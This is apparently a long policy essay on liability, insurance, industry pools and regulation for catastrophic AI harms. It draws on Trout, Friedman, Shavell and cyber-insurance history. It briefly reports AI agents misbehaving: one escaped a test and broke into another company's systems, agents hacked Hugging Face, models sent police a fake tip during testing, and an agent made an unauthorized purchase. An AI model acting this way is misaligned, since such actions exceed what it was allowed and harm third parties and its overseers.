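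Trout sees many problems to correct in frontier AI, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. He also points out that a company that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors. An accident at one developer could turn the public against all of them, but each would prefer the others to pay for preventing it. Trout expects these problems to be worst for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't a company's customers, since customers already punish a company whose chatbot makes frequent mistakes.

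He was surprised to conclude that limited assets mattered less than these other problems. He thinks OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Anthropic has over $130 billion in cash and still faces the same race, which makes his view more plausible.

Trout compares two ways of requiring insurance. The first would make many developers and deployers buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. He expects this to do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes, wait for claims before working out what to charge, and put little effort into each customer, while the largest developers would use captives (insurers they own themselves).

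He prefers to require much more insurance from a handful of frontier developers, perhaps $2 billion or more each, for named catastrophes only. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies almost always exclude. Coverage from a captive, an insurer owned by the developer itself, would not count, and the insurer would need a strong financial rating.

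Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of this cover, and he expects nobody would sell much more than $500 million. The developers would therefore need to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make existing insurers create a joint company to cover them. Trout thinks a mutual would work better because its members keep any savings from safer behavior. It could also borrow engineers from one member to inspect another, much as the nuclear industry does.

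Trout now works for AIUC, which could gain business from such a requirement, though he finished the research before joining and the company did not pay for it. One weakness of the proposal is that a discount for safety would be small compared with a leading developer's revenue. At a premium of 6% to 10%, cover of $2 billion would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, so a 25% discount would save a safer developer at most $50 million a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, $16.8 billion by thezvi's account, averaged $183 million a day, so it would earn $50 million in about six and a half hours.

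Premiums alone would therefore do little to slow a developer in a race. An insurer's refusal to provide cover would matter far more, because a developer required to have insurance could not operate without it. A mutual would then almost have the power to license its own members, and because there would be so few of them, each would have much influence over how the mutual used that power.

### What happened in cyber insurance

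Insurers have sold cover against hacking since the late 1990s, and many people expect AI insurance to develop in the same way. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that this precedent is discouraging, because cyber insurers did little to make their customers more secure.

The insurers lacked data because companies rarely had to report attacks other than breaches of personal data. They mostly assessed security through questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Insurers that asked for more intrusive checks risked losing customers to competitors. They therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent money on better security often paid no less.

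Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. After an attack, they supplied the customer with lawyers, who sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use that record in court. This made the customer less likely to lose a lawsuit but did nothing to prevent the next attack. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

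Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI, because many accidents will stay secret, people may not know whether a hacker used AI, and experts disagree about which safeguards work. Insurers may do better with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. For most other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff would rather governments required companies to report incidents than relied on liability and insurance.

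Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. He also thinks AI is easier to study than a new reactor was, because an insurer can cheaply attack a model to see how it fails. He would require more disclosure and remove the need to prove negligence after a catastrophe, to stop insurers from spending on lawyers instead of safety.

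Trout's evidence on pricing is good. In 2017, when NotPetya caused about $3 billion of insured losses, American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. He attributes the losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, and premiums later fell back. But an insurer's profits show only that it charges enough to cover its claims. Cyber insurers also protected themselves by excluding catastrophes, which Trout wants to stop AI insurers from doing.

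Even crudely priced insurance may help. If a developer's premium rises with the number of people using its model, regardless of what it spends on safety, the developer has to consider some of the risk before expanding. That would reduce the amount of risky activity, but it wouldn't make that activity safer.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The strongest evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from gas stations. Federal rules from the late 1980s required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, which can contaminate drinking water. Many states made this easy by creating public funds that paid for most of the cleanup. Owners typically paid the fund the same fee whether their tanks were new or rusting.

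Michigan's fund ran out of money and stopped taking new claims in 1995, so tank owners there had to turn to private insurers. The insurers charged more for riskier tanks, such as old ones with a single wall. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White used 14 years of records from individual stations to compare Michigan with neighboring states that kept their funds.

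Owners in Michigan responded to the new prices by closing or replacing the tanks most likely to leak, and leaks became more than 20% less frequent than they would otherwise have been. Yin and colleagues estimate that this prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental damage, or about $130,000 per leak.

Some of the decline might reflect less reporting, since owners have less reason to report a leak when no generous fund will pay for it. The closures and replacements are harder to explain by reporting. The study compares private insurance with a badly designed public fund, so it doesn't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. It is better evidence against charging everyone the same fee, which would apply to an AI fund that charged careful and careless developers the same levy.

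Other pollution studies are less encouraging. Trout cites research from China in which insurance for routine pollution seems to have made some firms more careless or improved their behavior only slightly. He thinks insurers try harder when a single accident could cost them a lot.

### Oil wells in Texas

An oil company is supposed to plug its wells when it stops using them, because an open well can leak oil and salt water into groundwater. A small company can avoid the expense by pumping until the oil runs out and then going bankrupt. Until the early 2000s, most Texas producers with clean records could pay the state a small annual fee instead of providing security for the cost of plugging their wells.

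Texas then required all of them to provide security, usually a surety bond. A company with up to 10 wells needed $25,000, while one with 100 or more needed $250,000. If the company failed to plug its wells, the bond seller had to pay the state. Bond sellers therefore charged more or refused to sell when a company had weak finances or a poor record. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a bond seller can demand its money back from the company, so a bond weakens the company's reason to be careful much less than insurance does.

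*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies the effects of the bond requirement. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, so some faced the requirement months before others. That makes it easier to separate the effect of the bonds from the effect of changes in the price of oil.

About 6% of producers left the market almost at once. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 5% on average. The largest 20%, which pumped most of the state's oil, produced as much as before. Companies abandoned fewer wells and broke groundwater protection rules less often.

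These results fit Shavell's judgment-proof problem, since the bonds changed little for producers that could already pay for their damage. Some of the small producers that left may have been worth keeping, but their worse records suggest that many should have left.

### Insuring a risk with little history

Both studies are more relevant to AI deployers than to the largest developers. Like a small Texas producer, the company that built the warehouse agent owed more than it had, with $1 million to cover half of a $10 million loss. If it had to carry $10 million of insurance, the truckers would be paid. Its insurer could also check for simple precautions, such as requiring a person to approve deletions. Thousands of companies run similar agents, so insurers could learn fairly quickly which precautions work, as they did with fuel tanks.

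Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Michigan's insurers already knew that old tanks leak more than new ones, and Texas could base its bonds on the cost of plugging a well. Nobody knows which features of a frontier model make a disaster more likely, and developers replace their models within months.

Trout points out that insurers have sometimes judged rare disasters well. In the 1970s nuclear insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, while a government study put it at once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate proved roughly right. But insurers failed to foresee the scale of the September 11 attacks, which cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their coverage. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger even with little data, but only if they have thought of it.

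Requiring a developer with $131.7 billion to buy $2 billion of insurance would add little to what victims could collect. The case for it depends almost entirely on whether the insurer would find dangers that the developer had missed or ignored, and we can't learn this from the evidence on the tanks or the oil wells.

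## Would shared or layered liability work better for AI catastrophes?

Suppose an AI system does $60 billion of damage to strangers, and the developer liable for it has only $20 billion in assets and insurance. Under ordinary tort law, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims lose the other $40 billion. Several proposals would collect more of the money from insurers, rival developers, the government or a fund that the industry pays into beforehand.

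### Capped liability with the state behind it

The proposal closest to nuclear law, in Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), would create special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the weapons involved or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, and victims could sue nobody else. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongly caused the harm or had failed to limit the damage.

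Trout would also cap the developer's liability well above what the developer could pay, and use compulsory insurance to cover part of the difference. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it only to make them do less. That is a weak reason for a cap, because doing less may be the right response to a model that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. A better reason is that a law can't require developers to insure their whole liability unless that liability is limited.

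Making only the developer liable avoids duplicate insurance but gives deployers less reason to take care, though Trout expects deployers to have less influence over accidents as models act more independently. The developer could also write contracts that let it recover money from a careless deployer. Exclusive liability normally allows this, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report whose contributors include insurers and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

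*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government sell insurance for losses too large to insure commercially. Any developer above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants the fee to fall when a developer reduces its risk, unlike fees in the nuclear program, which were a fixed rate multiplied by a plant's maximum power output. A nuclear operator could lower its fee only by choosing a smaller reactor.

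The government would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster and survey experts, including the developers, about its probability. Experts would earn a bonus for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group had predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10% of the group to put the chance of some disaster at 1 in 100, and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly if enough of the others answer honestly too.

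Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Developers would then have a reason to report dangers that raise their competitors' fees, and perhaps to exaggerate those dangers. Trout would keep developers a small minority of the respondents, and he accepts that the method needs more testing.

Part of the fees would pay for safety research. A matching formula would set each project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the developers' contributions and squaring the sum. A project that one developer supports with $4 million would get no public money, while a project that four developers support with $1 million each would receive $16 million in all. The formula favors research that would help the whole industry.

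Under this plan, the insurers, the developer and the government would each pay $20 billion of the $60 billion loss. This assumes that the loss is below the cap and that the developer has bought an extra $20 billion policy, far more than anyone sells today.

### Billing the rivals

When an American insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims up to a limit and bills the surviving insurers. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI developers. If one caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the others would pay the remaining damages in proportion to the risk each posed. A formula might estimate that risk from a firm's computing power, the number of parameters in its models, and its revenue from AI.

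Suppose the formula gives three rivals shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. They pay $20 billion, $12 billion and $8 billion, and the victims recover everything. Friedman would allow commercial insurance to pay out before this layer, so an extra $20 billion policy would halve the rivals' bills.

### A federal backstop, in stages

CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson. Private insurance might cover the first $500 million and an industry pool the next few tens of billions of dollars, with the government paying above that. Price-Anderson commits Congress only to consider paying, so victims could count on the money only if an AI law promised it outright.

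The argument for preparing early draws on the history of terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues recount that insurers withdrew from terrorism cover after September 11, 2001, which grounded aircraft and halted construction projects because bank loans required that cover. Congress created a government backstop the following year. A similar withdrawal after an AI disaster could hurt businesses that had nothing to do with the disaster.

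CSIS would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers exclude, since nobody can sensibly choose the size of each layer without it. The law would also have to define what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be and which official decides. Unclear terms can lead to long disputes. Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled the $1.4 billion case only in January 2024.

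Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market is forming. CSIS replies that if they are right, a government backstop will go unused and cost nothing. But a promise of public money can make firms less careful before anyone collects it. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism insurance backstop a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. They suggest that a government backing AI losses should ask for something in return, such as premiums or better security. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models.

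If four developers equally funded a $20 billion pool after the accident that caused the $60 billion loss, and owed nothing more, insurers would pay $500 million, each developer would pay $5 billion, and the government would pay $39.5 billion. The firm responsible would pay $15 billion less than under ordinary tort law. Lawmakers could prevent this by making that firm use up its own $20 billion first, which would lower the government's bill to $24.5 billion.

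### Paying without proof of fault

A no-fault fund for AI would need a payment schedule for different kinds of loss, such as unauthorized transactions or business disruption, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The truckers in the warehouse incident could then be paid without suing anyone.

Haykel also warns that administrators lack the loss data they need to set contributions, that the safest developers may leave a voluntary fund rather than subsidize the others, and that members may take less care because the fund pays for their mistakes. He proposes starting with a narrow trial, for example on unauthorized payments by financial agents. OpenAI's Operator agent once spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Such losses are easy to verify and price, but a trial based on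 them would reveal little about how to compensate the victims of a catastrophe.

Suppose four developers have each paid $5 billion into a fund before the $60 billion disaster. If the fund replaces lawsuits, the victims get $20 billion, no more than they would under ordinary tort law, and the responsible firm has paid only as much as each of its rivals. Haykel prefers to keep liability alongside a fund. The American oil spill fund, for example, can pay victims first and then bill the spiller. With a fund like that, the victims could also get the responsible firm's $20 billion, leaving them $20 billion short.

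Trout expects national compensation funds to create the worst moral hazard of any form of insurance, and cites the oil spill fund because it relies on a flat tax per barrel. The criticism seems unfair in that case, since the fund also bills spillers, but it is a good objection to a fund that replaces lawsuits.

The table compares the main versions of each design. It ignores legal costs and delays, and assumes that the rivals can pay.

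| Who bears the $60 billion, in billions | Firm responsible | Three rivals | Insurers | Government | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | $20 | – | – | – | $40 |
| Capped liability, extra insurance and state cover | $20 | – | $20 | $20 | – |
| Rivals pay the excess | $20 | $40 | – | – | – |
| Industry pool and federal backstop | $5 | $15 | $0.5 | $39.5 | – |
| No-fault fund in place of lawsuits | $5 | $15 | – | – | $40 |

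### Would rivals watch each other?

These designs also create different incentives to prevent the disaster. Suppose a developer could spend $300 million to lower the disaster's probability by one percentage point. This would reduce expected harm by $600 million but save the developer only $200 million under ordinary tort law, so the developer would not spend the money.

Under Friedman's rule, the developer still saves $200 million by taking the precaution, but its rivals now save $400 million between them. The largest rival alone saves $200 million, so it would gain by contributing the remaining $100 million of the cost. Under the industry pool, the federal government bears most of the risk and so gets most of the benefit of reducing it. Each of the four developers saves only $50 million, so the precaution isn't worth buying even if they all share the cost.

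State-backed insurance could work best. The developer would save the entire $600 million if the insurer and the government both recognized the precaution and lowered their charges by its full value, but only $200 million, as it does now, if neither noticed. Trout's plan therefore depends on someone measuring the risk well, while Friedman's depends on rivals using their influence.

Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all might prefer to put safety first but none trusts the others to do so. He expects shared liability to give them a reason to cooperate. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools that detect dangerous behavior, or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

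Evidence from insurance guaranty funds is discouraging. In a 1997 study of American insurers, the economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that investments became riskier after states created these funds, mainly at insurers owned by shareholders. Peer monitoring should have made investments safer. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because guaranty funds also give customers less reason to avoid a financially weak insurer. Shared liability for AI would weaken customer pressure less, since most victims of a catastrophe would never have chosen the developer.

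AI developers would also find it harder to monitor one another than nuclear utilities do. Utilities seldom compete for the same customers, so they lose little by showing each other their mistakes. An AI developer would have to reveal security flaws and unreleased models to its competitors. If one developer failed, a rival might also win its customers, which would offset part of the rival's share of the damages.

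Cooperation on safety could also break antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive in American courts, which weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would need to be narrow. Sharing test results does little harm to customers, but an agreement on release dates would let a few dominant companies decide when anyone gets a better model.

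### Must the responsible firm go bankrupt first?

Friedman's main answer to moral hazard is an exhaustion threshold, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible firm has run out of money, so the firm's own wealth acts as a deductible. He adds that ordinary tort law already has the same problem, because a firm that can't pay leaves the cost with its victims. Sharing liability at least moves that cost to rivals, which can press the firm to be careful. The example supports him, since the responsible firm has $20 billion at stake with or without the sharing rule.

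He is less sure that bankrupting the developer is always wise. The developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy its technology and hire its staff. Lawmakers could instead make rivals pay once damages passed a fixed amount or a set percentage of what the developer could afford, or let an official decide when rivals should pay. They could also keep the general rule that the developer's money must run out first, but allow exceptions.

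If rivals had to pay everything above $10 billion, they would owe $25 billion, $15 billion and $10 billion, and the responsible firm would keep half its money. The precaution would cost that firm $300 million but save it only $100 million. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans that the firm must repay, and restricting its access to government grants and safe harbors.

Loans would restore much of the lost incentive if the firm survived to repay them. Letting an official grant exceptions is riskier, because the largest developers could most easily argue that the country needs them. They might then expect a rescue and take less care, as banks do when they think they are too big to fail.

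### Can a formula measure risk?

Computing power and revenue are easy to check, but they mostly measure a firm's size. Two developers that train equally large models and earn the same revenue get the same score, even if one spends ten times as much on safety. A size-based score, like the nuclear fee that depended on a plant's power output, gives a developer some reason to limit its activity but little reason to make a given model safer.

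Each measure also misses some dangerous models. A measure based on revenue misses unreleased models, which earn nothing but can still escape from a test or be stolen. Friedman himself warns that a safety rule with a fixed threshold for model size could soon miss smaller but dangerous new designs, and a score that counts model size has the same weakness.

Regulators could add test results or inspectors' grades to the formula, much as the nuclear utilities' property insurer does when it sets premiums. But when rivals owe $40 billion, each percentage point of that bill is $400 million, so developers would dispute any judgment that affected their scores. Setting the scores each year, before an accident, would at least keep victims from having to wait for those disputes to end.

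### Could one disaster bankrupt several developers?

If the rival with the 50% share has only $10 billion, it fails too, leaving another $10 billion to collect. Splitting that between the other two in proportion to their shares raises their bills from $12 billion and $8 billion to $18 billion and $12 billion. Either might then fail. Investors could make this more likely by refusing to lend to any AI company after a disaster.

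Price-Anderson limits this danger by spreading the cost across 95 reactors and capping each owner's yearly payments. AI has far fewer companies to share a loss. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the general models that AI products run on. A yearly cap of $2 billion per developer would protect the largest rival, but that company would take ten years to pay its $20 billion. The government could advance the money to victims and collect it from the developers later, as Japan did after Fukushima.

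Catastrophe bonds could raise some of the money from investors who have no other stake in AI. Investors put up cash in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs, so victims don't depend on rivals staying solvent. The cover is expensive because the seller must set aside the full amount. Trout and colleagues note that these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, so they are unlikely to replace a $40 billion pool.

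### Newcomers, foreign firms and open weights

A new developer creates problems whether or not it belongs to the sharing scheme. If it belongs, even a 1% share of the $40 billion would cost it $400 million and could bankrupt it. If it doesn't, its victims can't collect from its competitors. Requiring established firms to cover its damage anyway would favor reckless newcomers. If a startup with $100 million caused the $60 billion disaster, its competitors would have to pay the remaining $59.9 billion.

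Trout is not very worried about barriers to entry because he expects a few companies to dominate the industry under any liability rule. A law could also require new developers to buy a minimum amount of insurance before training a large model. An insurer would then examine each startup before its competitors became liable for harm it caused, but the requirement would also keep out some careful newcomers.

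A foreign developer may have no assets that an American court can seize. The law could require it to join the pool before selling in the United States, but this wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download. If American developers had to cover harm from foreign open-weight models, they would be insuring competitors they couldn't inspect or expel. But if the pool excluded those models, a company could avoid joining by operating abroad and giving its model away.

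### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Henson (2025) also draws on nuclear law. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a Price-Anderson-style system for AI, with medical tools and self-driving vehicles among its examples. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) is more doubtful. Countries in the updated Paris Convention must arrange at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million of national money and €300 million from member states jointly. Copying these layers for AI could cause disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover different harms require.

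Nuclear power has few sites, and every one needs a license. Frontier AI has few developers, so a government could identify the companies that should pay, and a mutual insurer could learn a lot about each. But the harm can happen in thousands of other companies' products, which a developer can't inspect as closely as a utility inspects its own control room.

A large release of radiation can usually be traced. In 1986, instruments at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had admitted the accident. AI sometimes leaves good evidence too. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes an agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems over four and a half days. Investigators recovered roughly 17,600 of its actions, but a downloaded model may leave no such record.

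Reactors can operate for 60 years, so an owner expects to still be in business to pay a bill spread over several years. Some AI developers are only a few years old. The largest now have enough money to make an industry pool worthwhile, but an investment bust could change that quickly. Engineers can also estimate the damage from a reactor's worst accident using its fuel and the nearby population, but nobody can make a similar estimate for a general-purpose model.

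### When a criminal uses the model

The comparison is weakest for misuse. A reactor's operator controls the machine that causes the harm, whereas an AI developer may have lost control of its model long before an attack. Hilbert traces responsibility through the people who choose a system's goal, train it, deploy it, instruct it and monitor it. He would divide liability according to how specific each party's intentions were and how far it could foresee the result. He acknowledges that it is still unclear who owes what share when many parties build one system.

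That division can prevent Friedman's sharing rule from taking effect. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a power grid, causing $60 billion of damage, and a court assigns 70% of the fault to the criminal and 30% to the developer. Under several liability, the developer owes $18 billion and can pay it, so its rivals owe nothing. The criminal has no money, so the victims are not compensated for the remaining $42 billion. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes the full $60 billion. It pays $20 billion before going bankrupt, and its rivals pay the other $40 billion.

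A federal backstop could have a similar gap if the law covered only model failures, because a model that followed a criminal's instructions may have worked as designed. Trout's plan is better suited to this case because the developer alone would be liable, however much the criminal was at fault, and the statute could list attacks on infrastructure among the events it covers.

Even then, the victims would have to show whose model the criminal used. If nobody can identify the developer, its rivals can't be made to cover its debts. A no-fault fund could still pay if the evidence showed that some AI system had caused the harm. The American oil spill fund already pays in similar cases, when oil washes ashore and nobody can identify the ship.

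## Can liability replace safety regulation, or compliance replace liability?

Caps, pools and funds move money after someone has been hurt. A safety regulator can act earlier, by requiring a test before release and fining a developer that skips it, even if no accident follows. In autumn 2026 senior American officials argued that the threat of lawsuits makes new rules of this kind unnecessary. Some AI developers and policy writers have proposed nearly the reverse, which is to protect developers that follow safety rules from certain lawsuits.

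### Four factors

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run. Liability works well when companies know the risk best, can pay and expect to be sued, but regulation has the advantage when they can't pay or will probably escape a lawsuit.

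Developers usually know more about their own models than any official does, which favors liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that a regulator has to identify the right precautions now, before best practice is settled, while a court decides after the harm, when more is known. But governments know more about some dangers, such as which biological details would help someone build a weapon. A developer racing competitors may also not look very hard for flaws.

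Whether a company can pay for a disaster depends on the size of the losses relative to its resources. Anthropic's $131.7 billion would cover most accidents but not another pandemic, and the small company behind the warehouse agent could pay only a tenth of the truckers' losses.

The chance of a lawsuit varies just as much, because victims can often trace an agent that runs on its developer's servers but may be unable to trace a downloaded model. If victims manage to sue over only one in four of the harms a developer causes, the developer has no more reason to take care than if it owed a quarter of the damages for every harm.

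Courts act only after an injury, while inspectors cost money every year. Auditing 10,000 companies that run AI agents, at $100,000 each, would cost $1 billion a year. Auditing five frontier developers, at $10 million each, would cost $50 million. Inspection costs are therefore a good argument against closely regulating every deployer, but a poor one against regulating the few companies that train frontier models.

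Shavell thought that liability suits ordinary accidents and that governments should directly control many hazards to health and the environment. The warehouse incident is closer to an ordinary accident, while an engineered pandemic is clearly a hazard of the second kind. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows mathematically why using both is generally better. A regulator that can't see each company's risk will write a rule that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Under liability alone, companies that may escape suit or go bankrupt take too little care. A rule can set a minimum for everyone, and liability can push the riskier companies above it.

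### Lawsuits instead of rules

Treasury Secretary Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that Congress should not give AI companies "a blank check on liability", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He said the companies wanted a liability waiver in return for slowing down. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver, apparently from antitrust law, covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill that would have limited liability.

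Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the July incident in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, an AI company. Bessent added that the companies could slow down whenever they wanted.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, made the same case in more detail. He had stepped down as the president's AI czar in May but still co-chairs the president's council of technology advisers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they already faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He also argued that customers avoid models that behave unpredictably, so trading some power for reliability was good business. He objected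 to an approval process that would supersede product liability.

An approval process doesn't have to replace liability. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but does not see this as an argument against regulation. Europe is already combining liability with regulation. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points to Europe's new product liability rules, and regulators there can also fine companies under the AI Act.

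Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, makes a more modest case for relying on existing law. He argues that a job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether a biased manager, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm caused it. He thinks special rules for AI discourage its use and favor large companies that can afford the paperwork. This argument is persuasive for hiring tools, where discrimination law already covers the harm, but it applies less well to catastrophic risks from frontier models, which only a few very rich companies can build anyway.

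Relying on lawsuits also assumes that victims can win them. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies have any duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on a technology they consider useful. He expects victims to have to prove negligence, although he thinks negligence claims can still push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security.

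The administration soon wanted information that lawsuits had not produced. Stanciuc reports that in October Anthropic disclosed its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. A duty to report is a safety rule, although this one was vague.

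### The reward for not knowing

Ramakrishnan defends negligence law but thinks liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". Society depends on AI developers to find out what their models might do, and a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to investigate or to publish what it finds.

Suppose a developer suspects that its agent misuses passwords. There is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the expected harm is $40 million. A $1 million study would show whether the flaw exists, and a repair would cost $15 million. If the developer skips the study, victims have only a 25% chance of proving that it was careless. If it finds the flaw and does nothing, the study raises that chance to 90%, so the developer would rather pay for the repair.

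| Choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the flaw | $5 million | $20 million |
| Study it, and repair it if it exists | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |

The developer saves $3.5 million by not doing the study, although this costs society $11.5 million. Strict liability would help because the developer would pay for the study rather than owe the full $20 million in expected damages. But victims must still prove that the model caused their injuries, and an internal study could be the best evidence of that.

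One possible remedy is to copy aviation, where people can report their mistakes with some protection. In this example, keeping the study out of court would not be enough. A developer that found the flaw could leave it in place, because the expected damages of $10 million are less than the cost of the repair, so the study would still not be worth buying. Protected reporting works better if the report goes to a regulator that can order the repair, and if victims can still use the underlying logs.

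Another remedy is to require developers to study their risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to check that they do so properly. Illinois took a step in this direction on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework, pay for yearly outside audits and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. They will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be seriously injured. California and New York passed similar laws in 2025, but according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), Illinois is the first state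 to require yearly audits.

The penalties in SB 315 are small. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports a maximum of $3 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. Even if a law required the password study, the developer could skip it, pay that maximum penalty and still save $500,000. Audits may matter more than fines, because an auditor can tell officials about a danger the company would rather not examine.

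### How much should compliance count for?

A law can reward a developer in several ways for following a safety standard. Full immunity ends the victims' case. A rebuttable presumption of care makes the court assume that the developer was careful unless victims prove otherwise. Colorado's first AI Act, since replaced, gave companies such a presumption. Under ordinary negligence law, compliance is just evidence, which a jury can weigh against the other evidence.

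The difference matters most when the standard is weak. Suppose a developer passes the one test a standard requires. Its engineers then discover a danger that the test missed, a 5% chance of $200 million of harm to strangers. A $4 million repair would remove the danger, and a developer that made the repair would owe nothing. This table uses invented figures for the victims' chances of winning.

| What compliance earns | Victims' chance of winning if the developer does nothing | Expected damages | Does it make the repair? |
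|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | 0% | nothing | No |
| Immunity unless the developer was reckless | 20% | $2 million | No |
| A rebuttable presumption of care | 50% | $5 million | Yes |
| Evidence of care | 80% | $8 million | Yes |

The developer makes the repair only if victims have more than a 40% chance of winning. A presumption that was very hard to rebut would therefore work much like immunity. The exception for recklessness should cover this developer, which knew about the danger and ignored it. But victims would have to prove what it knew, and the exception gives other developers another reason not to look for dangers in their own systems.

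Stronger protection does have advantages. Courts make mistakes, and a company that can't tell what a jury will demand may withdraw a useful product or spend money on precautions that achieve little. A clear reward can also persuade companies to accept audits they could otherwise refuse. Haykel describes immunity as a "carrot" that, in principle, encourages companies to be open about their practices, so that others can spot problems before anyone is hurt. Immunity could reduce the disclosure problem if developers had to reveal what they found to keep that protection.

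Weil and Arnold oppose broad safe harbors for AI because a protected developer has little reason to take any precaution that the rules don't mention. They say such protection has historically been unusual in return for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. A developer that can't be held liable also has no reason to insure, so no insurer would inspect it. Weil and Arnold would let companies cite their compliance as evidence of care and leave the decision to the court. When Diana Levine lost her forearm because of a drug, the jury in her case could still find the warning inadequate even though the FDA had approved the label.

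### The Illinois immunity bill

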